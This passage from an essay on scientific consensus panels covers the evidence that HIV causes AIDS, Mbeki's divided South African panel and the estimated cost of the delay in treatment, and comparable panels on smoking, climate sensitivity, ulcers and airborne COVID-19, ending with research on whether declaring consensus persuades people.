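Michael Ascher and colleagues checked this in 1993, using the same San Francisco Men's Health Study that had supplied the committee's figures. According to NIAID's summary of their results, 215 of the 445 gay men with HIV developed AIDS over eight years of follow-up. None of the men without HIV did, 367 of them gay and 214 heterosexual. The researchers found no overall effect of drug use on whether men developed AIDS. Only men with HIV steadily lost T cells. Among men without HIV, moderate and heavy drug users had higher T-cell counts than men who used no drugs.

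A study in Vancouver contradicted the theory that nitrites, rather than HIV, caused AIDS. Martin Schechter and colleagues followed 715 gay men for a median of 8.6 years. AIDS developed in 136 of the 365 men with HIV and in none of the 350 without it. Among the infected men, 88 percent had used nitrites, and the proportion was the same in those who developed AIDS and those who didn't, so about 37 percent of the infected users developed AIDS. Among the uninfected men, 56 percent, or about 196, had used nitrites. If nitrites were the cause and HIV was irrelevant, about 70 of those 196 men should have developed AIDS too.

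Duesberg could reply that the uninfected men had probably taken smaller doses. That might reduce the expected number of cases, but even a quarter of the risk would have produced about 18.

Duesberg had attributed babies' illness to their mothers' drug use, and this claim could also be tested. The European Collaborative Study followed children born to women with HIV, and most of the mothers had a history of injecting drugs. None of the 343 uninfected children developed AIDS or a lasting immune deficiency. Among 64 infected children, 17 percent had died of HIV-related diseases by their first birthday. The 1988 committee had not given this comparison between infected and uninfected babies.

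### Haemophiliacs and laboratory workers

The most convincing later study concerned men with haemophilia, an inherited disorder that impairs blood clotting. Patients took a clotting protein made from donated blood, and contaminated batches infected many of them with HIV before anyone knew the virus existed. As with transfusions, this was a natural experiment, but much larger than the 13 cases the committee had described.

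Sarah Darby and colleagues published the British figures in 1995. Of 6,278 men with haemophilia, 1,227 caught HIV from their treatment between 1979 and 1986. Among those with severe haemophilia, 8 in every 1,000 died each year from 1977 to 1984. From 1985 to 1992 the annual death rate stayed at 8 per 1,000 for men without HIV but rose for men with HIV, reaching 81 per 1,000 in 1991–92.

In his 1988 reply to Blattner and colleagues, Duesberg had treated haemophilia itself as a health risk that might explain such deaths. The clotting protein was another possible cause, since men who took more of it were more likely to catch HIV. If either explanation were right, infected men with mild haemophilia should have done better than those with severe disease, because they were healthier to begin with and needed less treatment. But they did no better, and their death rate in 1991–92 was 85 per 1,000,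 compared with 4 per 1,000 for men with mild or moderate haemophilia before 1985. Horton called the haemophilia evidence decisive in The New York Review of Books, and it is hard to see how a dissenter could rebut it.

Koch's requirement that the microbe cause disease in a healthy host had not yet been met, but three laboratory accidents came close. Three workers with no other risk factors caught HIV from a concentrated laboratory strain, and all three lost many T cells. Investigators recovered the virus from each of them and confirmed by its genetic sequence that it was the same strain. One worker developed a type of pneumonia typical of AIDS 68 months after the first sign of infection and took no antiretroviral drug until 15 months after that, so AZT could not have caused the pneumonia. Three people is a tiny sample, but NIAID also reported that 17 of 42 American health workers with documented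 HIV infections from their jobs had developed AIDS by the end of 1994, despite having no other risk factor.

Research also undermined Duesberg's T-cell arithmetic. His figure for infected cells was far too low for the lymph nodes, where one group of researchers found HIV's genes in 25 percent of the vulnerable T cells early in the disease. In 1995 other researchers estimated that the body was losing and replacing more than a billion of these cells a day. Horton reported, however, that some specialists had come to agree with Duesberg that HIV does not deplete T cells mainly by killing the ones it infects. In 1996 they still could not say how it did deplete them.

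### The drugs that worked

Treatment should have been the simplest test of whether HIV causes AIDS, but for years the results were poor. A 1987 trial found that AZT helped patients with symptoms live longer. Later trials, including a large Anglo-French one called Concorde, found no benefit from giving it to infected people who were still well. Duesberg's theory that AZT caused AIDS was unreasonable, but these results gave him good reason for some of his complaints about the drug.

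The results improved when companies developed protease inhibitors, which block an enzyme that HIV needs to assemble new copies of itself. In early 1996 researchers reported a trial of one of these drugs, ritonavir, in more than 1,000 patients with very few T cells left. Over seven months the drug cut the death rate by more than 40 percent, to 4.8 percent, according to Horton in The New York Review of Books. Researchers assigned patients to the drug at random, so differences in how they lived could not easily explain the result.

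In 1998 Frank Palella and colleagues reported on 1,255 American patients with advanced HIV infection, treated in ordinary clinics as the new drugs came to be used in combination. Deaths fell by 70 percent, from 29.4 for every 100 patients per year of follow-up in early 1995 to 8.8 by mid-1997. A comparison over time cannot rule out the effect of other improvements in care, but the fall was very large and fitted the randomised trials. If anti-HIV drugs caused AIDS, as Duesberg believed, deaths should have risen when patients took several of them at once.

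### What persuaded specialists

Lilly's remark in February 1988 indicates that most specialists had already made up their minds by then, so neither the panel's authority nor the studies of the 1990s can have persuaded them. They relied on evidence from the mid-1980s, much of which the committee summarised in its two pages.

The later studies strengthened the case that HIV causes AIDS, particularly by making a confounder less likely. The cases among people with haemophilia and laboratory workers, together with the survival of patients on drugs aimed at the virus, left little reason to suspect a second germ or a harmful drug. Specialists had been right to accept the claim earlier, but the risk of error then was somewhat larger than the word "conclusive" suggested.

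None of it persuaded Duesberg, who still called HIV a harmless passenger virus in his 1996 reply to Horton in *The New York Review of Books*. Scientists also had to keep arguing the case in public. NIAID published its long review of the evidence, with a section addressed to the skeptics, seven years after the Institute had declared the matter closed. In 2014 *Frontiers in Public Health* published an article that revived the dissenting theories. The journal relabelled it as opinion and published commentaries against it before finally retracting it (*Retraction*, 2019). Virologists could ignore such articles because they knew the studies. A politician without that background who came across Duesberg's work would have found a member of the National Academy of Sciences saying in the Academy's own journal that the experts were wrong.

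## South Africa: a divided panel and a government that was not persuaded

Thabo Mbeki came across the dissenters' work in 1999, the year he became president of South Africa. Until then he had talked about AIDS much as other politicians did. *The deadly hand of denial* (Geffen and Cameron, 2009) quotes a speech from October 1998 in which Mbeki, then deputy president, warned that 1,500 South Africans caught HIV every day. A year later, and 11 years after the American finding, he told a house of parliament that AZT was toxic, asked his health minister to find out "where the truth lies," and urged members to read about the drug on the internet.

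*AIDS Policy in Post-Apartheid South Africa* (Nattrass, 2005) begins the story with Virodene, a supposed AIDS cure made from an industrial solvent. In 1997 its makers told the then health minister, Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma, that an "AIDS establishment" was blocking their research to protect drug companies' profits. She invited them to a cabinet meeting, where ministers gave them a standing ovation. The medicines regulator, however, refused to let them run a trial. In March 1999 Virodene's makers alerted Mbeki to a newspaper article calling AZT a medicine from hell.

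Mbeki took his doubts to Malegapuru Makgoba, an immunologist who headed the public Medical Research Council. Makgoba was an ally, and Mbeki had written a foreword for his book. Makgoba dismissed the dissenters' ideas as "pure rubbish," according to the South African Medical Research Council's *A Widening Idea of Health and Health Research*, but Mbeki was not persuaded.

Mbeki had some reason to distrust the drug industry. Nearly 40 companies were suing to block a South African law that would have lowered medicine prices. In 1998 a standard course of antiretroviral drugs, which act against HIV, cost 3,419 rand a month, and 77 percent of households earned less than 4,000. Mbeki's spokesman, Parks Mankahlana, wrote of "profiteering pharmaceuticals and their propagandists." But the companies' pursuit of profit had no bearing on the evidence that HIV causes AIDS, such as the finding that British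 haemophiliacs with HIV had died at ten times the rate of those without it.

### Who sat on the panel

In April 2000 the cabinet approved an international panel to advise the government. The first question in its terms of reference was what causes the immune deficiency that leads to death from AIDS. In 1986 the Institute of Medicine had told its experts to take the answer for granted.

The panel met for two days in May 2000 and two more in July (Presidential AIDS Advisory Panel, 2001). Thirty-two of Mbeki's invitees attended the first meeting and 30 attended the second, to which the secretariat added 15 people, mainly South Africans. Duesberg and Makgoba attended both meetings. Luc Montagnier, a co-discoverer of HIV, attended the first.

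Dissenters seem to have held about a third of the panel's seats, although Nattrass writes that the panel had equal numbers of dissenters and mainstream scientists. The panel's report does not label its members, but the arguments and proposals it attributes to them suggest that about 10 of the 32 people at the first meeting and 13 of the 45 at the second doubted that HIV causes AIDS. A third was still far more than the dissenters' share of scientific opinion, since a panel of 45 that mirrored the views of AIDS researchers might have had one dissenter or none.

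### Four days of meetings and a website

Between the meetings, members could argue on a private internet forum, but very few of those who accepted HIV as the cause of AIDS used it. David Rasnick, a dissenting chemist, started a thread called "Defenders of HIV, where are you?" and later one asking whether consensus had a role in science. Makgoba had arranged for the mainstream members to put their case on a separate website. When the July meeting opened, the health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, complained that they had been absent from the official forum.

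The mainstream members did argue their case in person. Lynn Morris, a South African virologist, described an American study in which 62 percent of the infected people with the most virus in their blood developed AIDS within five years, compared with 8 percent of those with the least. This was good evidence against the idea that HIV is harmless. Clifford Lane, an American researcher, said his laboratory had repeatedly shown HIV destroying T cells, and invited the government to send scientists to watch.

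The dissenters agreed on little except that the mainstream view was wrong. Duesberg thought HIV was real but harmless. Eleni Papadopulos-Eleopulos and Val Turner, who worked in Perth, Australia, thought nobody had proved that the virus existed. Rasnick argued that AIDS did not exist, and would disappear at once if governments banned HIV tests and stopped the use of antiretroviral drugs.

Papadopulos-Eleopulos and Turner even wrote that anyone who accepted the existence of HIV could easily refute the other dissenters' arguments. Antiretroviral drugs, for example, could not be the original cause of AIDS, because doctors had diagnosed the disease five years before anyone took them. The panel's report describes two camps, but if the panel had asked each member what caused AIDS, it would have found one large group and several small ones that contradicted each other.

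### Two sets of advice

The report lists each camp's recommendations separately. The dissenters wanted the government to suspend all HIV testing and said it should "under no circumstances" give AIDS patients antiretroviral drugs. They wanted to spend most of the money on malaria, tuberculosis, nutrition and clean water. They also recommended massage and yoga to detoxify the body, and research on garlic and ginseng.

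The mainstream members wanted testing for pregnant women, more condom use and national guidelines for treatment. They cited trials in which AZT had cut transmission from mother to child by 37 to 67 percent. Nevirapine, another antiretroviral, was cheap and easy to give, and had cut transmission by 48 percent in a Ugandan trial.

Both camps favoured better sanitation, less poverty and treatment for sexually transmitted diseases, but the government had little need for a panel to recommend these. A minister could cite the report to support either answer to the urgent question of whether pregnant women with HIV should get nevirapine.

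The panel also listed ten research proposals. Three came from a working group of Duesberg, his ally Harvey Bialy, Makgoba and the American public health official Helene Gayle. Their main study would cost $75,000 and compare South African and American test results on the same 2,500 blood samples. It was a sensible way to check the accuracy of HIV tests, and laboratories had already started on it, but it could not show whether the virus caused disease.

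Dissenters wrote the other seven proposals. Duesberg wanted to follow 1,500 healthy men with HIV and 1,500 without it, recruited from the army or the mines. If HIV caused AIDS within five to ten years, he calculated, the infected group should produce one or two cases a day. He had made a mistake. If 1,500 cases fall evenly over five to ten years, the daily number is between

1,500 ÷ 3,650 ≈ 0.4 and 1,500 ÷ 1,825 ≈ 0.8.

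It would be lower still if many of the men had caught the virus recently, which was likely in a young epidemic. A result that fitted the HIV theory could therefore have seemed to refute it. The San Francisco and Vancouver studies had already followed infected and uninfected men for about eight years, with a clear result.

Rasnick and another dissenter, Claus Köhnlein, wanted to find out whether HIV or antiretroviral drugs did more harm. They proposed to infect 40 chimpanzees with HIV, give half of them the drugs for life, and compare them with 20 uninfected animals. They themselves noted that no chimpanzee had ever developed AIDS from HIV. If that continued, the drugs would have had no disease to prevent, so the experiment could only have made them look harmful.

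### Why there was no finding

Nobody on the panel had the job of reaching a conclusion. The facilitators kept the discussion running smoothly, and the report's author wrote that they and the note-takers "were not judges." The author also avoided assessing anyone's arguments. The panel could have agreed only if Duesberg or his opponents had changed their minds during four days of meetings, and Duesberg had already held his position for 13 years.

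The author defended the choice of members by arguing that a panel of people with the same beliefs would give biased advice, which is a fair criticism of the American committee. Its eight members agreed with one another and produced a unanimous finding, while Mbeki's panel split. In both countries, whoever picked the members had largely decided the result, so neither result is much evidence about HIV.

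Equal treatment makes sense when well-informed people are evenly divided, but here it misrepresented the science. A reader who knew only this report would think that specialists were split over the cause of AIDS. Mbeki could have heard the dissenters without creating that impression by having both sides present evidence to scientists from neighbouring fields who had taken no side, and requiring those scientists to give an answer.

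The report's conclusion also confuses the cause of AIDS with its mechanism, which the American committee had kept separate in 1988. The conclusion cites how HIV depletes T cells as an example of something science had yet to explain, and suggests that this gap could support a policy based on either view.

The press widely criticised the report as a waste of time and money, according to Journ-AIDS's *2000*. Mark Heywood of the AIDS Law Project, a South African legal group, called its recommendations "limited, confusing and damaging to public health."

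### Five thousand signatures

While the panel was still meeting, AIDS researchers organised their own statement, the Durban Declaration. More than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed it, and *Nature* published it in July 2000 to coincide with an international AIDS conference in Durban. *The Durban Declaration* opens with the scale of the epidemic, including 24 million people with HIV in sub-Saharan Africa, and calls the evidence that HIV causes AIDS "clear-cut, exhaustive and unambiguous."

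Signatories had to hold a doctorate or a medical degree, and the organisers asked people who worked for commercial companies not to sign. Times Higher Education counted a dozen Nobel prizewinners among the signatories. Jerry Coovadia, who co-chaired the conference, said 160 South African scientists had signed, most of the country's HIV scientists. In Health-e News' *Scientists re-affrim assertion that HIV causes AIDS* (2000), he denied that the statement was an attack on Mbeki and said its drafters had used the "least offensive language" possible.

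The signatures measured scientific opinion much better than the panel did. They were not a random sample, since people who disagreed had no reason to sign, and they added no new data. The Declaration was also not fully independent of the panel's mainstream camp, because Makgoba helped to edit it and other panel members signed it. Still, the dissenters probably could not have collected 5,000 signatures under the same rules. *Nature* printed a letter that September titled *The Durban Declaration is not accepted by all* (2000).

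The government was unmoved. Mankahlana warned that if anyone gave the Declaration to the president, it would end up "among the dustbins of the office." Excluding company employees did not help, because ministers already regarded independent academics as agents of the industry. Nattrass reports that when Coovadia asked Mbeki to keep out of scientific debates, the health minister and two colleagues had called Coovadia one of the "frontline troops for the pharmaceutical industry." If a government believes that the whole profession is corrupt, it will see additional signatories as further participants in a conspiracy.

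Mbeki also had an argument that did not depend on claims of corruption. He wrote to the leader of the opposition that it was absurd for a government to make decisions simply because scientists had expressed views. Elected leaders do have to weigh costs and values on which scientists have no special authority. But whether nevirapine protects babies is a factual question, and Mbeki had no better source on it than the trials.

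### Courts, activists and the cabinet

Political pressure, rather than the Declaration, led Mbeki to withdraw from the public debate about AIDS science in October 2000. Newspapers had ridiculed him, and the trade unions allied with his party had turned against his position. His health minister still resisted the drugs after he withdrew.

The Treatment Action Campaign, an activist group founded in 1998, fought the drug companies and the government at the same time. It joined the government's side in the companies' lawsuit over medicine prices, which the companies dropped in 2001. Competition from generic drugs and further campaigns brought the price of standard treatment down to 211 rand a month by 2009. The group also took the government to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2002 in favour of a national programme to protect babies from infection. In October 2003 a cabinet revolt forced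 the health minister to accept antiretroviral treatment in public hospitals and clinics.

Geffen and Cameron give the activists much of the credit. Neither is neutral, since Geffen was the campaign's treasurer and Cameron, a judge, took antiretroviral drugs himself. But the Harvard School of Public Health's *The cost of South Africa’s misguided AIDS policies* (2009) also attributes the government's programmes to the group's "relentless pressure."

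Policy improved again in 2006, when the deputy president took charge of it. By mid-2008 more than 550,000 South Africans were receiving treatment through the largest public programme in the world. Mbeki resigned under pressure that September, for reasons that went well beyond AIDS. His successor appointed a health minister who had long criticised Mbeki's AIDS policy.

### The cost of the delay

*Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues, 2008) estimates the harm done by the government's resistance between 2000 and 2005. It uses the number of AIDS deaths each year as the number of people who needed treatment. It then estimates the share of patients who got the drugs and the share who could feasibly have got them, and multiplies the difference by the number of deaths.

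| Year | AIDS deaths | Share treated | Share judged feasible | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 270,000 | under 3% | 5% | 5,400 |
| 2001 | 270,000 | under 3% | 10% | 18,900 |
| 2002 | 290,000 | under 3% | 20% | 49,300 |
| 2003 | 290,000 | 3% | 30% | 78,300 |
| 2004 | 320,000 | under 10% | 40% | 96,000 |
| 2005 | 320,000 | 23% | 50% | 86,400 |

Where the table gives an upper limit, the researchers used that limit. For 2005 the calculation is 320,000 × (50% − 23%) = 86,400. The six years add up to 334,300 deaths. Treatment would have postponed these deaths, and they assumed an average delay of 6.7 years, so the loss comes to about 2.2 million years of life.

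They used a similar method for babies. They assumed that 60,000 caught HIV from their mothers each year and that nevirapine would have prevented 47 percent of those infections. They judged that the government could have reached 5 percent of infected pregnant women in 2000 and 55 percent in 2005. The shortfall implies about 35,000 avoidable infections.

The estimated number of deaths depends mostly on how much treatment South Africa could feasibly have provided. Botswana was treating 85 percent of patients by 2005 and Namibia 71 percent, so a target of 50 percent looks modest, although both countries have far smaller populations. With a maximum of 40 percent, the estimate falls to 226,800 deaths, and with 70 percent it rises to 503,300. If no programme could have started before 2002 but the later targets are right, the estimate is still 310,000.

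Money was short, but in two cases it cannot explain the delay. In 2000, the manufacturer of nevirapine offered the drug free for five years, but the government restricted its use. The Global Fund, an international body that pays for AIDS treatment, awarded a $72 million grant to KwaZulu-Natal, the province with the most HIV, and the government obstructed it.

The estimate of years lost is probably too low. aidsmap's *HIV treatment in South Africa has had "astounding" benefits* describes a later model in which patients who started treatment between 2004 and 2011 gained 11 to 13 years. At 11 years each, the 334,300 deaths would mean about 3.7 million years of life lost.

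Nattrass (2008), in *AIDS and the scientific governance of medicine in post-apartheid South Africa*, made a separate estimate, using a demographic model to compare the country with the Western Cape, a province that had defied national policy and used the drugs more widely. She calculated that if the whole country had matched the Western Cape, 343,000 fewer people would have died between 1999 and 2007, and 171,000 fewer would have caught HIV. The province is in some ways a better comparison than Botswana because it was under the same national government, though it is richer than most of the country.

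The death totals estimated by Nattrass and by Chigwedere and colleagues are similar but cover different periods, although AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths* treats the similarity as confirmation. Nattrass's total works out to about 38,000 deaths a year, and the other to about 56,000. By either estimate, the delay caused hundreds of thousands of deaths.

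The panel's failure to reach a finding caused few of those deaths. Nattrass argues that the panel helped Mbeki and his minister present the science as unsettled and so delay the drugs. But by February 2000, three months before the panel first met, the minister had already rejected two reports in favour of AZT from the country's own medicines regulator. A unanimous panel would have given activists and judges another document to cite, but it would probably not have changed Mbeki's mind.

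## How other panels fared, and whether declared consensus changes minds

The American committee and Mbeki's panel each reached the result its membership made likely. In 1962 the US Surgeon General, Luther Terry, tried to avoid this problem. He wanted a committee on smoking and health whose answer the tobacco companies could not dismiss as the work of their enemies.

### A committee the tobacco industry could veto

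In July 1962 Terry brought together government agencies, medical societies and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association. They listed more than 150 scientists and doctors, and any organisation could strike a name without giving a reason. Eugene Guthrie, the committee's staff director, recalled in a 1990 interview for the LBJ Library that each side could "blackball anyone they wished." Donald Shopland, who edited many of the later Surgeon General's reports, told the Cancer History Project that two industry representatives also helped write the selection criteria.

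The organisations took care to remove anyone who had taken a public position on smoking, and Terry chose ten men from the remaining names. They included a statistician, an epidemiologist, a chemist and a pharmacologist. This rule excluded many of the people who knew the subject best, because they had already said what they thought. The committee made up for this by using more than 150 consultants, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*, and it reviewed over 7,000 articles.

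Terry also had the committee judge only how dangerous smoking was, and left others to decide later what to do about it. The 1988 AIDS committee did both jobs at once.

Much of the evidence came from comparing the smoking histories of people with and without lung cancer, and from following smokers and non-smokers over time. The committee estimated that an average smoker had nine to ten times a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer. Nobody could experiment on people by assigning them to smoke, so the link might have had another explanation. The statistician Ronald Fisher had suggested that a gene might make people both more inclined to smoke and more likely to get cancer.

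Jerome Cornfield and colleagues had answered this in 1959. They showed that if smoking were harmless and a gene explained the whole ninefold difference, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 10 percent of non-smokers carried it, at least 90 percent of smokers would have to carry it too, and nobody knew of a gene remotely like that.

The same argument is much weaker for smaller differences. Smokers' overall death rate was 70 percent higher than non-smokers', and a confounder only 1.7 times as common among smokers could in principle explain that. The committee matched its wording to the strength of the evidence. CDC's *A History of the Surgeon General's Reports on Smoking and Health* records that the committee called smoking a cause of lung cancer in men but only a probable cause in women. It did not call smoking a cause of heart disease,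 where the difference in risk was much smaller, though later Surgeon General's reports did.

Terry released the report on Saturday, January 11, 1964, to limit the effect on the stock market and get into the Sunday papers. Cigarette sales fell by as much as 25 percent in some parts of the country, according to American Heritage. Congress required warnings on cigarette packs in 1965, and cigarette advertising ended on American television and radio in 1971. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965, compared with about 12 percent in 2022. Taxes, indoor smoking bans and decades of further reports also contributed to this decline.

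Specialists already knew that smoking causes lung cancer when Surgeon General Luther Terry's advisory committee reported it in 1964. A study group formed in 1956 had concluded that heavy smoking causes the disease, and Terry's predecessor had said much the same in 1959. The committee added a verdict from people whom the tobacco companies had been free to reject. The companies still disputed the finding in public for more than 30 years, but their veto made it hard for them to complain that their opponents had packed the committee.

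### Forecasting with five model runs

In July 1979 nine scientists met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, under Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The White House science office had asked the National Academy of Sciences how far to trust predictions that carbon dioxide would warm the Earth. Nobody had yet observed a clear warming attributable to the gas, so the group had to make a forecast.

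In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, Charney, Arakawa and colleagues narrowed their question to how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. They wrote that they were not competent to predict how human society would behave, which ruled out forecasting how much fuel people would burn.

Doubling the gas traps about 4 extra watts of heat for every square metre of the planet. The Earth then warms until it gives off enough additional heat to restore the balance. If each degree of warming makes it give off λ more watts per square metre, the warming is

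ΔT = 4 ÷ λ.

If nothing changed except the temperature, λ would be about 4 and the warming about 1°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which also traps heat. This cuts λ to about 2 and raises the warming to 2°C. Melting snow and ice uncover darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight, which brings λ down to about 1.7 and the warming up to 2.4°C. The group thought its estimate of λ could be wrong by 0.8 in either direction, partly because of clouds, which gave a warming range of roughly 1.6 to 4.5°C.

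Charney and colleagues then looked at five simulation runs from two American laboratories, with average warmings from about 2 to 3.9°C. Only one of the five had been published. The group judged that one laboratory's models probably understated some feedbacks and that the other's overstated them, so it took 2°C as a rough lower bound and 3.5°C as a rough upper bound. It then widened the range by half a degree at the bottom and a full degree at the top, where high clouds made the estimate less certain. The final estimate was 1.5 to 4.5°C, with 3°C the most probable value. The group described its reasoning about the two bounds as "at best informed guesses."

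This estimate has held up well. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a best estimate of 3°C. By then researchers had four more decades of data and far better models, and the world had warmed by more than 1°C.

The comparison makes the 1979 group look a little better than it should, because a range three degrees wide is easier to hit and the group was vague about how sure it was. It gave its figure a "probable error" of 1.5°C, which normally means the range has only an even chance of containing the true value, but elsewhere it wrote simply that the warming would be in that range. Still, the group ruled out negligible warming, which was probably what the White House most needed to know.

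Although the field was young, the group could put bounds on its forecast because everyone involved accepted the underlying physics. The group consulted Richard Lindzen, a Harvard scientist who later became one of the best-known critics of mainstream climate forecasts. Lindzen has argued that clouds will offset much of the warming, but he accepts that doubling carbon dioxide would by itself cause about 1°C. His disagreement with other climate scientists is largely about λ. The value of λ is therefore a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's mind about a larger dispute, and researchers can work on it by measuring clouds and water vapour.

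The energy balance also limits how wrong anyone can be, because the heat has to go somewhere whatever the clouds do. Nobody has a similar equation for the behavior of an AI system more capable than people, so a panel on AI catastrophe could not use this method, however good its members were.

The group was also wise to leave human behaviour out of its physical estimate. It noted that carbon dioxide would double by about 2030 if fossil fuel use kept growing at 4 percent a year. Growth was slower, and by 2025 the concentration had risen only slightly more than halfway to double its pre-industrial level. This did not affect the estimate, which did not depend on when the doubling happened.

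The effect on policy was small. The group warned that the oceans might absorb so much heat that the warming would stay hidden for decades. Verner Suomi, who chaired the Academy board that oversaw the work, wrote in the foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." Governments did not agree on a climate treaty until 1992, and global emissions kept rising afterward.

### Ulcers and a recently unpopular theory

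Doctors in the early twentieth century blamed stomach ulcers on stress and diet, and later doctors blamed acid. In 1982 two Australians, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, isolated a spiral bacterium from patients' stomachs, and they later argued that it caused most ulcers. Many specialists were sceptical, and acid-blocking drugs were selling well. In February 1994 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked a panel to consider the question.

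The NIH's standard format resembled a short trial. Twenty-two speakers presented evidence over a day and a half, and the audience could question them. A separate panel of 14 then wrote a statement in private and finished it by the third morning. The NIH barred advocates from the panel, which included stomach specialists, a paediatrician and a lawyer. Marshall gave two talks and helped plan the conference but had no seat on the panel. Another speaker gave a talk titled "Limitations of the Helicobacter pylori Hypothesis." The NIH limited advocates to giving evidence, whereas Mbeki's panel let them help write the conclusions.

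The NIH statement *Helicobacter pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1994) distinguishes between several claims about the bacterium. The panel thought it well established that the bacterium inflames the stomach lining. Virtually everyone with the bacterium had the inflammation, which cleared up when doctors cured the infection. Two people had also swallowed the bacterium and developed the inflammation.

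It was harder to show that the infection caused ulcers. Nearly all patients with ulcers of the duodenum, the first part of the intestine, were infected, but most infected people never got an ulcer, and researchers had no good animal model. The best evidence came from treatment. When doctors eliminated the bacterium, fewer than 10 percent of patients had another ulcer within a year, a substantial reduction. The panel recommended antibiotics, alongside acid-blocking drugs, for every ulcer patient with the infection.

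This was a sensible way to deal with incomplete evidence, because a doctor can find out whether antibiotics prevent ulcers from returning without knowing why some infected people stay well. The panel could therefore be firmer about treatment than about cause, and it acknowledged that a causal link with ulcers was "more difficult to establish."

The panel was more cautious about stomach cancer. Three studies that followed people over time found more cancer in infected people, but fewer than 1 percent of infected Americans would ever develop it, and nobody had properly tested whether treatment prevented it. The panel declined to recommend treating the infection to prevent cancer. Four months later the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the bacterium as a cause of cancer in humans. The two groups did not strictly contradict each other, because they were answering different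 questions, but the NIH panel's doubt about causation soon looked excessive. Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

### "Not airborne"

On March 28, 2020, the World Health Organization posted on Twitter: "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne." It said the virus spread mainly in droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech. These droplets fall to the ground within a metre or two, while an airborne virus travels in much smaller particles that can float across a room and build up in stale air. Distancing and handwashing help against droplets, but people also need ventilation and better masks against an airborne virus.

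No panel had voted on this social media post, but it reflected the advice of the organisation's infection-control experts. They wanted strong evidence before calling a disease airborne, partly because hospitals would then have to give staff close-fitting respirators, which were scarce. But they also lacked strong evidence that the virus was not airborne. They could have said they did not know and recommended opening windows as a cheap precaution.

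Contrary evidence soon appeared. On March 10 a choir in Washington State had rehearsed with one singer who had symptoms. Of the 61 people present, 53 became ill, including that singer, and it is hard to see how coughed droplets could have reached so many. Some probably shared chairs and snacks, so the case was not conclusive by itself. In July 2020, 239 scientists supported an open letter asking health authorities to recognise airborne spread. The organisation conceded within days that it could not rule this out in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. It did not plainly describe the virus as airborne until December 2021, about 21 months after the post. Its chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, later said she regretted that it had not called the virus airborne much earlier.

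A set of university lecture notes, *What Is This Thing Called Science?* (2020), distinguishes between spontaneous and curated consensus. A spontaneous consensus forms when nearly everyone in a field comes to agree without anyone organising it. A curated consensus forms when officials need to act and ask the field to decide. Curating can be necessary because scientists can argue for a very long time. But if it happens too early, funders stop paying for research on the basic questions, and people who still have doubts come under pressure to drop them.

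The evidence that HIV causes AIDS included patients who caught the virus from transfusions, and those cases were much closer to an experiment than the rest of the evidence. The notes leave them out and describe the 1988 statement as a partly curated consensus that may have come a bit quickly, because it rested only on association. That description better fits the dispute over airborne transmission, where officials declared the question closed while the relevant experts, including physicists who study aerosols, were still arguing about it.

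A field can also reach consensus too late, which in general is neither better nor worse than reaching it too early. If the Surgeon General had waited for a complete account of how smoke causes cancer, many more people would have taken up smoking. The harm a mistake would do matters too. The premature denial that the virus was airborne left people sharing stale air with a deadly virus, whereas a premature statement that it was airborne would have led people to open windows unnecessarily and might have diverted respirators from other uses.

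### What the better panels had in common

The smoking, climate and ulcer panels all answered narrow questions and attached different degrees of confidence to different claims. Each also had a good deal of relevant evidence or theory before it met. The "not airborne" post addressed a narrow question but lacked the other two advantages.

Speed does not seem to have been the problem, since Charney's climate group met for five days and the ulcer panel for less than three. Neutrality was not essential either. The smoking and ulcer panels kept out advocates, but Charney's group included prominent climate scientists such as Akio Arakawa, who had spent his career building models like the ones under review. Neutral members probably matter more when the public suspects a conflict of interest, as it did with smoking.

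These four well-known cases were chosen with their outcomes in view, so they cannot prove a rule, and a different selection might suggest the opposite. In 1984 an NIH panel with the same format as the ulcer panel advised nearly all Americans to eat less fat and cholesterol. Its central claim, that lowering blood cholesterol prevents heart disease, has held up well. Its dietary advice has held up less well, and in 2015 the government dropped its numerical limit on cholesterol in food. The panel had neutral members and held a public hearing, but its advice still went further than the evidence on diet justified.

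### Doctors who heard and did not change

The NIH had been running conferences like these since 1977. It created the program because of growing concern about whether some medical procedures worked and why practice varied so much between doctors, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The NIH Consensus Development Program*. Because the conferences were meant to change what doctors did, researchers had an unusual chance to check whether a panel's conclusions had any effect.

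The RAND Corporation, a research institute, carried out the evaluation. *Changing Medical Practice Through Technology Assessment* (Kanouse, Brook and colleagues, 1989) reports on the program's efforts to spread its findings and their effects on physicians. In one part of the project, researchers compared patient records from randomly selected hospitals with the panels' recommendations, which they treated as the standard of care, according to the National Academies' *Effectiveness and Outcomes in Health Care*. The recommendations included testing every breast tumour for hormone receptors and letting low-risk women who had had a caesarean try a vaginal birth the next time.

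The researchers checked 12 recommendations from four conferences against the records of 2,770 patients at ten hospitals in Washington State. The records covered the two years before each conference and the second year after it. The conferences were moderately successful at reaching the right doctors, but mostly failed to change how those doctors treated their patients.

Ten hospitals in one state are a limited sample, and some doctors may have needed more than two years to change. The study also had no comparison group of hospitals that had not heard of the recommendations, so it could have missed an effect if practice would otherwise have got worse. Still, these doctors were a favourable audience for a panel. They had scientific training and no political reason to resist, and the advice concerned their daily work. If they carried on as before, a panel should not expect its authority alone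 to sway legislators or the public much.

### Telling people that scientists agree

Psychologists have tested the more direct approach of telling people that nearly all scientists accept a claim and then asking what they think. In *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, Van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. They measured effects in standard deviations, dividing the gap between two groups' average answers by the typical spread of individual answers. Reading about the consensus once raised people's estimate of how far scientists agree by 0.55, but raised their own belief in the scientific claim by only 0.12. Results for climate change and genetically modified food were similar to each other, and there were too few vaccine experiments to judge.

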